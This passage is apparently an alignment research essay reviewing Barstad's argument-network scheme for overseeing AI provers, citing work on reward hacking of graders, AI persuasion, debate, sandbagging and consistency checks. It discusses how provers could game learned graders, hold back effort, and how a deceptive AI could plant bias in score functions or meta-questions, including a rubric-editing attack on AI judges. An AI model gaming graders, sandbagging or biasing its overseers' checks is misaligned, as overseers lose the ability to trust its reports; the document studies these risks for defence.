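This shows that a long search for high scores doesn't always produce nonsense, even when the score comes from a learned model. But each competition problem had a correct solution, and writing a valid proof was one way to score well. A prover that has to defend a false claim can score well only if the grader misses a flaw. If the grader never detects the flaw, the automatic labels also mark the proof as perfect in the training data. Repeating the check 64 times doesn't fix this, because repetition only helps catch flaws that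 the grader sometimes detects.

Two years of progress in models does not remove the trade-off between a grader's accuracy and its speed. *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small proof writer with a similar kind of reward. Its grader had to agree closely with human evaluations but also be fast, because a slow grader holds up training, so the project used a fairly small model. Barstad's prover would need forecasts for every step of every draft, so its developers would feel the same pressure to use a faster predictor than the one they trust most.

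*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the effects of training models with weak and strong graders, which marked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. A weak grader agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and a strong one agreed on 92%. With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The strong grader reduced the problem, but throughout training the panel still rejected a significant share of the criteria that the grader newly marked as met.

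That last measure would suit argument networks. An average over all steps includes many easy ones that the prover could always get right, so operators would learn more by checking the kinds of steps that the predictor used to reject and now accepts, where a newly learned trick would appear.

The operators would also need to know whether such steps are valid, because human verdicts alone would not reveal a mistake that people share. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment with a verifier deliberately designed to check only the last part of an answer. Every correct answer passes, but so do answers whose mistakes all come earlier, and both earn the same reward. The paper proposes auditing some answers for true correctness and using the results in training. In Barstad's scheme, a computer-checked proof could sometimes serve as the audit.

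### How easily can AI persuade people?

Provers that train against predicted verdicts might discover how to persuade people without being taught. There is now good evidence that AI can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed people's attitudes more than ordinary people or elite competitive debaters did. AI also shifted attitudes 5.9 percentage points more than 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations and shifted attitudes by 6.9 points.

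These results make it hard to argue that people are safe from AI persuasion because they are experienced or because a machine lacks the human touch. They are weaker evidence on whether people would accept an invalid step, since a conversation can change someone's attitude to a policy by giving them good reasons.

A conversation also gives an AI far more ways to persuade. It can choose its topics, respond to doubts and try another approach when one fails. In a further study, which compared AI with canvassers at raising real donations, the researchers asked people whether their conversation partner had done such things as stir their emotions, make them expect to regret not giving, or lead them from small commitments to larger ones. A prover that can only fill in the blanks in a template can't do most of this, and it never sees the reviewer's reply. The reviewer may not know which conclusion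 the step supports. But a conversation can also persuade by supplying information, and a prover can do the same if the rules let it introduce assumptions that reviewers have no good way to check.

### Magicians working under other magicians' rules

Barstad's main reply to the problem of search is to restrict what the prover can search through. He compares this to stage magic, where a huge number of tricks rely on far fewer techniques, so a rule against one technique stops every trick that needs it. The audience can even require a magician to announce in advance any unusual question, such as what is in someone's left shoe. Similarly, he points out that a perfect chess player can't beat a mediocre one after giving up enough pieces.

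Barstad would leave the rules to AI systems because, he argues in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, systems that can fool people can also guide them towards the right answer. He did not expect most of his restrictions to be enough alone, but hoped a combination would be.

Suppose a million possible arguments of a certain length would convince reviewers, but only 1,000 of them are sound. If each convincing argument is equally easy to find, a search for one will find an unsound argument 99.9% of the time. Making the arguments more convincing doesn't necessarily help, because the unsound ones may be just as convincing. A rule helps if it removes a larger share of the unsound arguments than of the sound ones. If it keeps one in ten of the sound arguments and one in 10,000 of the unsound ones, about 100 of each remain, and the chance of finding a sound one rises from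 0.1% to about 50%.

Alignment researchers have disagreed about how much such counts prove. Most of the convincing texts a person could write are also wrong, yet people can often delegate work to others, because someone who reasons honestly doesn't pick at random from everything convincing. This is a fair objection to using the count as an estimate. It is less reassuring about a prover that optimizes only for a high score, since honest reasoning is just one way to get one.

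Restrictions also work only against errors that depend on what they forbid. The sorting argument can shift between two senses of "larger" without emotional appeals or vague language, and each step could fit a template. Requiring every use of a term to have the same definition would probably catch this error, but a capable prover would then look for one that satisfies the new rule as well. It is unclear whether such errors would become scarce or only take longer to find.

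Developers could test this by training two provers to score well on predicted verdicts, one writing freely and the other restricted to templates. They would use claims about mathematics and code whose truth they know, including many false ones. At several stages of training, reviewers who had seen neither prover's work before would judge steps from both. If Barstad is right, reviewers would accept more and more invalid steps from the prover that writes freely, while the rate for templated steps would stay low however long training continued. If the rate for templated steps eventually rose just as far, the templates would only have made the search take more computation. The developers would also have to count how many true claims the restricted prover could still support, because templates could keep out invalid steps simply by blocking all arguments.

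Researchers could test the comparison with magicians by giving the prover's successful tricks to another AI, having it write new rules, and training a fresh prover under those rules. Over many rounds, they could measure how much each new prover has to search before reviewers accept one of its invalid steps. Repeating the experiment with stronger provers, while keeping the reviewers' skill the same, would show whether the rules still work as the gap in skill grows.

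## Does it help to ask for arguments on both sides?

Whatever rules the operators choose, they need to find out whether provers can still get high scores for false claims, and they have no known answers to check the most important claims against. Barstad's main suggestion is to ask a prover for the best argument it can write for a claim, and then for the best one it can write for the claim's negation. If both arguments score highly, the operators know that at least one argument for a falsehood got a high score, even if they don't know which.

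Asking for arguments on both sides could catch a mistake in the sorting argument that reviewers of single steps would probably miss. That argument used "larger" in two senses, so it seemed to show that the program sorts every list of decimals. A prover arguing the opposite can give the program the list 3, not-a-number, 1 and point out that 3 still comes before 1 in the output. Reviewers could hardly reject that, so both sides would score highly, and the operators would know something was wrong before anyone had noticed the two senses.

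The claim about the program was easy to argue against because it covered every input, so one failing input would refute it. The claim "This AI system will never deceive its users" might be false only because of what the system would do in circumstances that nobody knows how to create. A prover could then struggle to argue for the negation, even though it is true.

### Wiggle room and reach

Barstad describes wiggle room and reach in words, but both can be defined precisely. Let *S*(*x*) be the highest score that any permitted argument for the claim *x* can get, and let *t* be the score at which operators start to trust a conclusion. The score function has wiggle room on *x* if *S*(*x*) and *S*(not *x*) are both at least *t*, and *x* is within the function's reach if at least one of them is. Over a set of questions, wiggle room is the share for which both scores are at least *t*, and reach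 is the share for which at least one is.

These definitions refer to the best possible arguments, but operators see only the best ones that provers have found. Two high-scoring arguments for opposite conclusions prove there is wiggle room. If provers find no such pair, there may be none, or they may not have searched well enough.

Barstad applies the idea to any requirement an output has to meet. In one of his examples, an AI has to produce a list of integers whose product is 97, which would count as an argument that 97 is not prime. Although 97 is prime, the list 1, 97 meets the requirement as he words it. Requiring at least two integers, all greater than 1, removes the loophole. The other side can then prove that 97 is prime by showing that it leaves a remainder when divided by each of 2, 3, 5 and 7. An argument about a large program would have far more places for a loophole than this small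 example.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the claim is true. The two requests could turn out in four ways:

| Best score for the claim | Best score for its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | The operators get the right answer |
| 0.93 | 0.91 | Wiggle room, so the scores don't settle the question |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | The question is out of reach |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | The operators get the wrong answer |

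The operators don't know that the claim is true, so they can't tell the first row from the last. In both rows, one side scores high and the other scores low.

If these four rows were all the questions, reach would be 75% and wiggle room 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.92 would remove the wiggle room without reducing reach, but a slightly better prover could close a gap of 0.02. At a threshold of 0.945, only the question in the first row would still get an answer.

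Raising the threshold or banning a form of argument can never increase wiggle room or reach, because it only removes arguments that used to pass. Operators have to measure both, since a score function that gives every argument zero has no wiggle room but also no reach. A good rule removes many contradictions and few answers, though Barstad expects to lose some reach even then. For example, if provers could use only exactly defined terms, they could still argue that a program returns the same items in ascending order, but not that it does what its users want.

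In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad imagines operators discovering in their first measurements that an AI can get mathematicians to accept steps that imply almost anything. They could use that result as a baseline, add a rule such as counting only steps that reviewers are very sure about, and see whether contradictions became harder to produce. One measure he suggests is the number of steps a prover needs to reach a contradiction. If a new rule raised that number from 12 to 4,000, it would have made contradictions harder to produce, although a fast prover might still write 4,000 steps easily.

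Barstad also proposes a contest that tests more than the final conclusion. A second AI receives an argument network written by the first and builds its own. A program then merges the two networks, combining identical steps. The second AI wins if the merged network contains high-scoring steps with contradictory conclusions, at least one of them from the original network. This could expose a false intermediate claim in an argument whose final conclusion nobody can refute. A third AI can then challenge the second AI's network in the same way. Barstad wants AIs to earn points for demonstrating that they can fool people, so that failures of the method are visible.

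### Falsehoods that never produce a contradiction

Wentworth objected that a score function can reward false conclusions even if it never rewards contradictory ones. Barstad agreed, and called the absence of contradictions necessary but not sufficient. The last row of the table gives an example of this problem.

The case in that row can arise without manipulation, because reviewers can all share a false belief. In 1975, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. If a prover had argued then that bacteria cause most ulcers, expert reviewers would probably have rejected the crucial steps and accepted a careful argument that bacteria don't.

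The test can still be useful. As an invented example, suppose that of 1,000 questions, 600 are like the first row of the table, 100 like the second, 250 like the third and 50 like the fourth. If operators requested an argument for only one side of each question, chosen at random, they would get about 425 high-scoring arguments, of which 75 (18%) would be for false conclusions. If they requested both sides and ignored every question without a clear winner, they would get 650 answers, of which 50 (8%) would be wrong, and stricter rules against contradictions would not prevent those 50 errors.

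Barstad replies that a false belief has consequences, some of which people can check. He would reward provers for high-scoring arguments whose conclusions can be disproved safely and easily. In 1975, a prover could have argued from the accepted view to the conclusion that antibiotics don't cure ulcers, and a trial would have shown that they do. Checking is even easier with software, because a prover can include a program in its argument and predict the output, and the operators only have to run the program.

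Barstad thinks true claims are so interconnected that it would be very hard to keep a falsehood consistent with everything people can test. That is plausible for a general mistake, such as a bad rule of inference, which would affect thousands of arguments. It is less convincing for a narrow one. If an AI system behaves badly only in one rare situation, a false claim about that situation may contradict nothing the operators can observe. A score function could also have a built-in bias toward certain conclusions, so he would look for contradictions between different score functions too.

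### Arguments that are meant to be weighed

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, thought the test misunderstood how people reason. A good reasoner often finds arguments on both sides and weighs them. If good arguments must never support contradictory conclusions, an AI can't offer one argument for a claim and another against it. Steiner wanted AI systems and their designers to treat arguments more like drafts than finished products.

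The objection is clearly right about some arguments. Suppose 200 of 300 studies favour a drug, but the largest and most careful study finds no effect. Someone could reasonably argue either that the drug works or that it doesn't, without making a mistake. A reader who knows both arguments is better informed than one who has seen only the winning argument.

Barstad replied by distinguishing two senses of being convinced. A tentative argument moves people somewhat towards its conclusion, while a firm argument seems to demonstrate that the conclusion follows from its assumptions, even if someone could still doubt the assumptions. Tentative arguments can reasonably point in opposite directions, but if two firm arguments from the same assumptions do so, either one of them contains a mistake or the assumptions are inconsistent. The contradiction test is meant for firm arguments, and Barstad accepts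 that this excludes some good arguments.

He hopes to make some tentative reasoning firm by stating in the argument how to weigh the evidence. A prover could conclude that, given a stated rule for weighing studies, the drug probably works. Another prover could show that a different rule gives the opposite result. These conclusions would not contradict each other, and people could see that their disagreement is about the rule. Argument networks could similarly explore what follows from principles of logic that mathematicians disagree about.

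This makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't settle it, because someone still has to choose the rule for weighing studies. How to choose it may be the hardest question. Barstad said he was unsure how much uncertain reasoning can be converted this way.

Steiner also doubted that human evaluation of arguments can serve as ground truth, even under carefully created conditions. Barstad's reply that other methods also depend on human judgement is fair, but a trial of antibiotics can overturn a belief that every reviewer holds. The contradiction test can do that only if somebody connects it to such a trial.

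Steiner's first impression was that the scheme relied heavily on the score function. He compared proposals like this to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to their models to keep the Earth at the centre. Barstad, who disagreed, took this to mean that the scheme adds complexity to hide an unsolved problem, since anyone who could write a function that separates good arguments from bad ones would have more or less solved alignment already. The contradiction test partly answers that objection, because operators can sometimes use it to discover that a score function is bad without knowing how to write a good one, though they can't use it to confirm that a function is good.

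### Provers that hold back

The test also assumes that provers try equally hard on both sides, and Barstad left open how to ensure this. Suppose one draft in 1,000 gets a high score, whichever side it argues for. If a prover writes 5,000 drafts for the claim and only 50 for its negation, there is a 94% chance that the claim passes and the negation fails. The operators would then see a clear winner, but only because the prover wrote more drafts for that side.

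Even without any plan to deceive, a prover trained to be honest might argue less well for claims it considers false. This would help the operators when the prover is right, but it would also make the prover's mistakes look well supported.

Carro and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found some evidence that language models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. They recorded the models' views on subjective questions and then had the models debate those questions. In direct comparisons of quality, however, the arguments that went against the models' earlier views were rated higher. So the models may have been quite capable of writing good arguments for the other side, and operators who measured effort by quality alone could have missed the difference in persuasiveness.

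Barstad proposes having several AI systems compete to expose wiggle room, which requires at least one of them to try its best on each request. If five systems each independently held back half the time, all five would hold back on only about 3% of requests. But systems with similar training could easily hold back on the same requests. Operators could also test for holding back by including false claims for which they already have a high-scoring argument and checking whether the systems find one too. However, a system that recognised these tests could work hard only on them.

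### Bets in place of searches

Searching for the best argument on both sides of every question could take an enormous amount of computation. Barstad suggests that AI systems could instead bet on what a search would find. In his example, an AI bets that there is at least a 99.97% chance it could write an argument scoring 88.2 or more for some claim. A rival can bet against it. The operators run some searches to settle the bets, and, as in his Bayes-games, the rules penalise overconfidence.

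A full test of 10,000 questions would take 20,000 searches. The operators could instead collect bets on all of them and run a few hundred searches, choosing some at random and others because the two systems disagree. If an AI's bet is 99.97% but its real success rate is 99%, 100 random searches have a 63% chance of including at least one failure. Confirming that the rate is as high as 99.97% would take thousands of searches.

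Bets could also help with questions that no search could settle directly, such as which of a huge number of possible score functions has the least wiggle room. An AI could propose one and bet that no rival will find a much better one. Bets could also replace smaller parts of the process, as when a fast model estimates what a slower, more accurate step predictor would predict for a reviewer's answer.

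Language models have not been good at this kind of bet. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen had models debate each other and repeatedly estimate their chance of winning. The estimates averaged 72.9% at the start and about 83% by the final round, although the two sides' chances must average 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance. These models had not been trained to earn money or points from their estimates, so such training might correct much of the overconfidence. But two rivals would not correct each other if they both expected to do well for the same bad reason, or if they had agreed to leave a contradiction undiscovered.

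Even perfectly calibrated bets predict only what a search would find, so an honest AI should bet on a falsehood if it would score 0.94 and the truth would score 0.10.

### Does the true side have an advantage?

Comparing two arguments is most useful if the truth is usually easier to argue for. Experiments on debate give some evidence of whether it is, especially those that compare debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a judge hears from a single adviser who defends an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

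In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate and consultancy with people. Judges had to answer a question about a long passage that only the debaters and advisers could read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy.

The consultancy figure is useful here because Barstad's provers also write their arguments separately. If judges accept right answers at a rate *a* and wrong answers at a rate *b*, their accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. An accuracy of 74% therefore means that *a* is 48 percentage points higher than *b*. This is a large advantage for right answers, but wrong advisers could still win often. For example, if judges accepted 90% of right answers, they accepted 42% of wrong ones. If those results were independent, both advisers would convince the judge on about 38% of questions, which is a lot of wiggle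 room.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Again only the debaters could see the passage, and a tool marked quotations that appeared in it. Human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges were 76% accurate, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

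That setting favours the honest debater, who can often refute a false claim with a quotation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when advisers defended assigned answers. But it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a passage that the judge couldn't see. Results on the other tasks were mixed. Arguments about code are more like those other tasks, because reviewers' usual difficulty is following the code, even when they can see all of it.

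Training seems to matter too. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates and found that AI judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. They found no such improvement when they trained single advisers to persuade a judge without an opponent. This is a problem for Barstad's proposal, because a prover that earns a score for its own argument is closer to the single adviser. The contest to extend another AI's network would help, because it gives provers an opponent that tries to find a contradiction in what they wrote.

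A later paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), tested people who already had views on the claims they judged, which were about Covid-19 and climate change. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with a debate between two AI systems than with a single AI adviser. On the Covid-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15 points, while sceptical judges gained about 5. Hearing both sides therefore helped people with mistaken beliefs, but less than it helped the others. In Barstad's scheme, people with mistaken beliefs are the reviewers who could produce a consistent falsehood.

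Guan and Hou's 2026 experiment with a prover and an estimator doesn't settle the question either, because its models were so small. None of these experiments had people judge isolated steps of two opposing arguments, so the size of the truth's advantage in Barstad's scheme is still unknown.

### Consistency checks on other AI systems

Researchers have used contradictions to test AI systems whose answers they can't easily check. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for answers that could not all be right. For example, a chess engine should evaluate a position and its mirror image the same way when mirroring doesn't affect play. An engine far stronger than any human sometimes gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. In a test of legal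 decisions, an AI granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

These results support Barstad's claim that people can expose errors without knowing the right answer. They also show that an occasional contradiction doesn't make a system useless, because the chess engine would still beat every grandmaster. Operators would want to know how often contradictions occur and whether they affect the kind of claim in question.

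Consistency can also be a sign of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measured how much a trader could profit by betting against a forecaster's inconsistent predictions. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can bet against both and make money whoever wins. Forecasters that were more consistent by this measure also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

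However, nobody had trained those forecasters to pass the checks even if their forecasts got worse. A forecaster that gives every statement a 50% chance never contradicts itself about a claim and its negation, but it is useless. A prover or score function trained to avoid contradictions could find a less obvious way to avoid them without becoming more accurate.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, where they studied a method for finding what a language model knows. The method searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation, in the hope that this pattern represents truth. They proved that patterns for features unrelated to truth can meet the same requirement. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each text, the method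 often detected which word they had added instead of whether the statement was true.

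## Who writes the score function, and what stops it favouring chosen conclusions?

People could write a score function themselves, based on their own standards for a good argument. But Barstad thought their function might still leave a lot of room to argue for a chosen conclusion, so he wanted AI systems to propose better ones, as magicians might set the rules for other magicians.

This looks circular. If operators could trust an AI to tell them when human judgement is reliable, they could apparently skip the arguments and ask it whether the program works.

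Barstad replies that operators don't have to trust the AI, because they can grade a score function in ways that they can't grade an answer. If an AI says that a million-line program is safe, operators who can't check the program can't reward a true answer over a false one. But a score function applies to thousands of questions. Operators can measure its wiggle room and reach, compare its results with known answers, and limit its length and complexity. They need a set of measures on which only an honest function could do well, so that even an AI that wanted to deceive people would have to write an honest function to win.

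### Three ways to avoid contradictions

Barstad sketches two very crude score functions. One gives high scores to arguments that are rigorous and not misleading, and the other to arguments for conclusions that the function's author likes. Neither would ever support contradictory conclusions, so we can't tell them apart by asking for arguments on both sides. An AI with complete freedom could submit itself as the score function and approve whatever it chose.

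He argues that a function with low wiggle room must have at least one of these features:

- **Good judgement:** it counts reviewers' predicted verdicts only in conditions where people judge correctly.
- **Intelligence:** it works out for itself which conclusions to favour.
- **Built-in bias:** its code favours particular conclusions.

A score function that counts only correct judgements can't support both a claim and its negation, so it has low wiggle room. A function that doesn't track good judgement can also have low wiggle room, so Barstad plans to prevent or discourage intelligence and built-in bias in score functions. This would make low wiggle room evidence that a function tracks good judgement.

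### Restricting what the AI can write

Barstad would set a low limit on the length of the score function's source code, deduct points for length even below that limit, and limit computing time. A short program has no room for an intelligent system or a long list of favoured conclusions. It also has no room to predict human answers, so it would get predictions from external step predictors, whose code wouldn't count. He expects a biased function to need everything an honest one needs plus extra code for the bias, as with the program that calculates the area of a square, so it should lose to a competent rival's honest function.

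The AI would also have to assemble its function from parts that people had made, using what Barstad calls a function-builder. The builder might offer many fragments of code and rules for combining them, or just a finished function in which the AI can only choose a few numbers, such as how confident reviewers must be before a step counts. People may know roughly what a good function looks like without knowing the best settings. They wouldn't have to read the AI's functions, because a computer can check that each one uses only permitted parts.

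A score function gets much of its information about a step from predicted answers to meta-questions, so a free choice of questions would make it easy to introduce bias. Barstad's example is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. An AI trying to convince people that they can (P=NP) could have its function use the predicted answer to "Is it concluded here that P≠NP?" for every step and subtract points for a yes. A list of approved questions would prevent this. Barstad would also limit the number of questions, perhaps to 40. If a function needed all 40 to keep out misleading arguments in general, adding a question aimed at one conclusion would displace a useful one and increase wiggle room.

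People may not have a good list of questions. In that case, the AI could propose new ones, and predictors would estimate what reviewers would say about them. Barstad illustrates the levels with a step that assumes 4 is a prime number:

| What the question is about | Example |
|---|---|
| The step | Do you agree with this statement? |
| How the step is presented (a meta-question) | Is it clear how to interpret this statement? |
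| The meta-question | Does that question seem aimed at a narrow topic? |

Reviewers could also compare a new meta-question with ones that people had already approved. The AI could use the new question only if reviewers would probably find it no more suspicious than those.

Finally, Barstad would keep the function from receiving information about the topic. People would divide the function into parts that each receive only what they need. The part that scores a step wouldn't receive the rest of the argument, and the part that combines the scores wouldn't receive the contents of the steps. For a step in the sorting argument, the part that scores it might receive only a template number and some predicted answers, such as a 0.98 chance that reviewers accept the step. Barstad would test the function by having AI systems guess the argument's conclusion from what each part receives, and the function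 would get a better score the worse they guessed.

The shape of an argument could still reveal which conclusion it supports. To refute the claim that a program sorts every list, a prover may need only one failing list and a few steps, whereas an argument for the claim must cover all lists. A score function that penalised short arguments would therefore hinder refutations, even if it had no information about sorting. Provers could also mark arguments for a favoured conclusion, for example by always using an even number of steps, and the function could reward the mark. A competing prover that noticed this could use the same mark for the opposite conclusion and expose the trick, but only if it wasn't cooperating with the others.

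Barstad also suggests letting a rival AI simplify a submitted function. If removing three lines changes only a few of the conclusions it supports, those lines look like a special exception, and their author loses points. However, a line might affect very few conclusions and still be needed, such as one that rejects careless reasoning about the value "not a number".

### Comparing the functions that pass

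Even with all these restrictions, an AI may have many functions to choose from. Barstad therefore proposes a second-level test, which looks for contradictions between permitted functions. Suppose two of them give these scores to the best arguments about a program:

| Score function | Best argument that the program works | Best argument that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.93 |

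An AI that can choose which of the two functions to submit can also choose the answer, even though each function seems to settle the question and neither leaves room for a different answer.

More exactly, let *F* be the set of functions that obey the restrictions and meet the operators' standards, including low wiggle room. Let *S<sub>f</sub>*(*x*) be the highest score that function *f* gives to any permitted argument for the claim *x*, and let *t* be the score at which operators trust a conclusion. There is second-level wiggle room on *x* if *F* contains functions *f* and *g* for which *S<sub>f</sub>*(*x*) and *S<sub>g</sub>*(not *x*) are both at least *t*. Operators would look for it by asking AI systems to find such a pair and write the two high-scoring arguments.

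Barstad compares a deceptive function to a bowl that is watertight except on Sunday afternoons, which is usually harder to design than one that never leaks. But even if deceptive functions were as easy to design as honest ones, both kinds could meet the operators' standards, and the second-level test could expose the conclusion on which they differ. A deception would stay hidden only if every honest function fell short of the standards that the deceptive one meets. This is a good argument because operators don't have to assume that honest functions are simpler. They only need one honest function that meets the standards and an AI willing and able to find it.

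The people who choose the restrictions may also be unsure how strict to be. They could make a builder that produces other builders, some with tighter limits on code and some with fewer approved questions, and look for contradictions among all the resulting functions. Barstad predicts that if his assumptions are right, functions that are correct on every claim people can test will also agree on claims people can't test. Agreement should increase as the restrictions become stricter. If he is wrong, AI systems should be able to find permitted functions that support opposite conclusions.

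### How much bias fits into a short program?

A length limit prevents a score function from storing a separately chosen answer to every question. There are fewer than 2^10,000 programs shorter than 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters. A million yes-or-no questions have 2^1,000,000 possible sets of answers, so programs that short can produce only a tiny fraction of them.

But a deceptive AI might need only a few falsehoods to be accepted. Picking out one question in a million takes about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of code. Picking out a hundred takes about 1,470 bits, or roughly 184 characters. The function would also need a way to recognise those questions despite the restrictions, and an instruction for what to do with them. Even so, a limit that rules out a million separate verdicts could leave room for all the exceptions the AI needed.

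Deducting points for length is stricter than setting a limit, because a function with even 20 wasted bits could lose to a shorter honest one. This works if the competitors get very close to the shortest possible function. If the best functions found so far are hundreds of bits longer than necessary, an AI with a slightly better design could add an exception and still win.

A score function can have a general bias without naming any particular question. Suppose the reviewers who feel most confident also tend to trust AI systems too readily. A one-line rule giving extra weight to confident reviewers would look sensible, but it could favour, across thousands of arguments, the conclusion that AI systems are safe.

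The choice of meta-questions can also introduce bias. There are about 2 × 10^42 ways to choose 40 questions from an approved list of 200. Every function must specify its 40 questions, so a biased selection can be as short as an unbiased one. If several selections did equally well on the operators' tests, a deceptive AI could submit the one that favoured its preferred conclusion.

Research on AI judges shows that such a bias can be hard to notice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the rubrics these judges use, describes an attack by Ding and colleagues that makes subtle, natural-looking edits to a rubric while keeping its original criteria. The edits push the judge's preferences on a chosen subject in a consistent direction. The most effective edits reduced accuracy on that subject by up to 27.9% without lowering the judge's results on the benchmark.

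Approved meta-questions work much like the criteria in a rubric, so similar changes could bias a score function that passes ordinary tests. The second-level test might catch them because it checks for the pattern seen with the original and edited rubrics, which both do well on the benchmark but disagree on the target subject. The test would have to include the right subject, and somebody would have to submit the unbiased version.

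The same kind of experiment could test Barstad's claim that bias lowers a score function's own score. Researchers could ask some AI systems for the best score function they can write and others for one that also favours a chosen falsehood. If the biased functions always scored clearly lower, his restrictions would be working. If they scored about the same, the experiment would show whether the second-level test could still distinguish them.

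### Errors that every permitted function shares

The second-level test compares score functions, but those functions may all rely on the same step predictor. Suppose the predictor gives a false step a 0.99 chance of acceptance when only 60% of reviewers would accept it. Every permitted function then receives 0.99, and a thousand functions could agree on the false conclusion even if their own code is unbiased.

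The predictor's code doesn't count towards the length limit, so it could contain many such exceptions. The predictor might also help decide which new meta-questions reviewers would approve, so it could influence the restrictions as well as the scores. Operators could reduce this risk in the second-level test by letting the two functions use different predictors, so that a fault in one could show up as a contradiction. A fault shared by all the predictors would still go unnoticed.

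Perfect predictors would not remove errors that the reviewers share. In the ulcer example, a function that favours experienced doctors and one that favours cautious doctors would both have supported the wrong conclusion in 1975. They would have done so without needing intelligence or built-in bias, and without tracking good judgement about ulcers. Barstad's list of three ways to get low wiggle room therefore omits a fourth, which is following people who are consistently wrong.

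His bowl analogy also counts against him here. A function that scored claims about ulcers correctly would have to discount the reviewers' beliefs about them, which could take an extra line of code. The correct function would then contain the special exception, and a penalty for length would favour the mistaken one. If operators included the result of an antibiotics trial among the known answers, functions that followed the doctors' beliefs would lose points. If a false belief has no consequence that anyone can safely test, agreement between functions would show only what reviewers believe.

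### How could people tell that the rules are accurate?

When Wentworth first skimmed the proposal, he thought it would fail if people lacked the expertise to judge the arguments, or even to realise that they lacked it. He saw no built-in way to find out whether reviewers were answering correctly or whether the system was asking the right questions. After Barstad sent him a shorter summary, he raised more specific objections. He asked why restrictions would make high-scoring arguments more trustworthy if the people who chose the restrictions didn't really understand what they were doing. He also asked how, if a superintelligent AI can describe when people are hard to fool, a human could get it to do so or tell that its description is accurate.

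Barstad answered that the AI would express the patterns as a score function, and the operators would test what the function does instead of having to believe the AI's description. High-scoring arguments on both sides of a question, or for a conclusion that people can safely disprove, would show that the patterns were wrong or incomplete. The second-level test would then check whether the restrictions had left the AI free to choose its conclusions.

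He added that people could be misled without noticing only if their restrictions made it nearly impossible to defend a falsehood on most questions, and also nearly impossible to defend the truth on a few questions that nobody can test. If the restrictions merely failed to keep out falsehoods, AI systems could earn points by producing contradictions.

That seems unlikely to happen by accident if the few questions are unrelated, but more likely if they have something in common. For example, claims about how an AI system would behave in situations nobody has created are all hard to test, and reviewers might share the same mistaken intuition about all of them.

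Wentworth's 2023 post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* makes a broader version of his objection. It begins with a comedy video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI to resemble this client. They wouldn't know what to ask for or recognise a bad result, so they couldn't get better results by trial and error. He recommends that people learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial understanding would help.

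A later review of the post objected that checking an idea is generally easier than inventing it. The reviewer pointed out that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer didn't think that was true, but still saw a problem in trusting explanations on a subject where people can't test the results.

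In the comments, another reader suggested that people might at least be able to check an AI's plans for checking alignment. Wentworth compared this to the client from the video hiring someone to plan how to check the drawings, when she would do better to draw some lines herself. His comparison is a good warning about builders that make other builders. Each new level gives operators another chance to find a contradiction, but someone who can't tell whether a meta-question is fair may find it even harder to judge a rule for approving meta-questions.

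Barstad answers part of the complaint about unnoticed failure, because his operators would reward AI systems for exposing the operators' mistakes, and the client in the video has no such procedure. But the procedure can only reveal failures that produce a contradiction or a checkable false prediction. Wentworth's demand for expertise still applies to choosing the restrictions and to shared mistakes that no permitted function would contradict.

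### When the simplest model tells people what they would believe

Researchers had already examined a similar hope, that honest answers would be the simplest. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to make an AI report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Their work at the Alignment Research Center uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. One model, the predictor, predicts what a camera in the vault will show after various actions. It may predict that a thief will tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

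People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the right answer. Two kinds of reporter could do well on these cases. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. Both give the same answers in easy cases, but when people can't see a theft, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the training answers add to the problem, because a human simulator can copy them.

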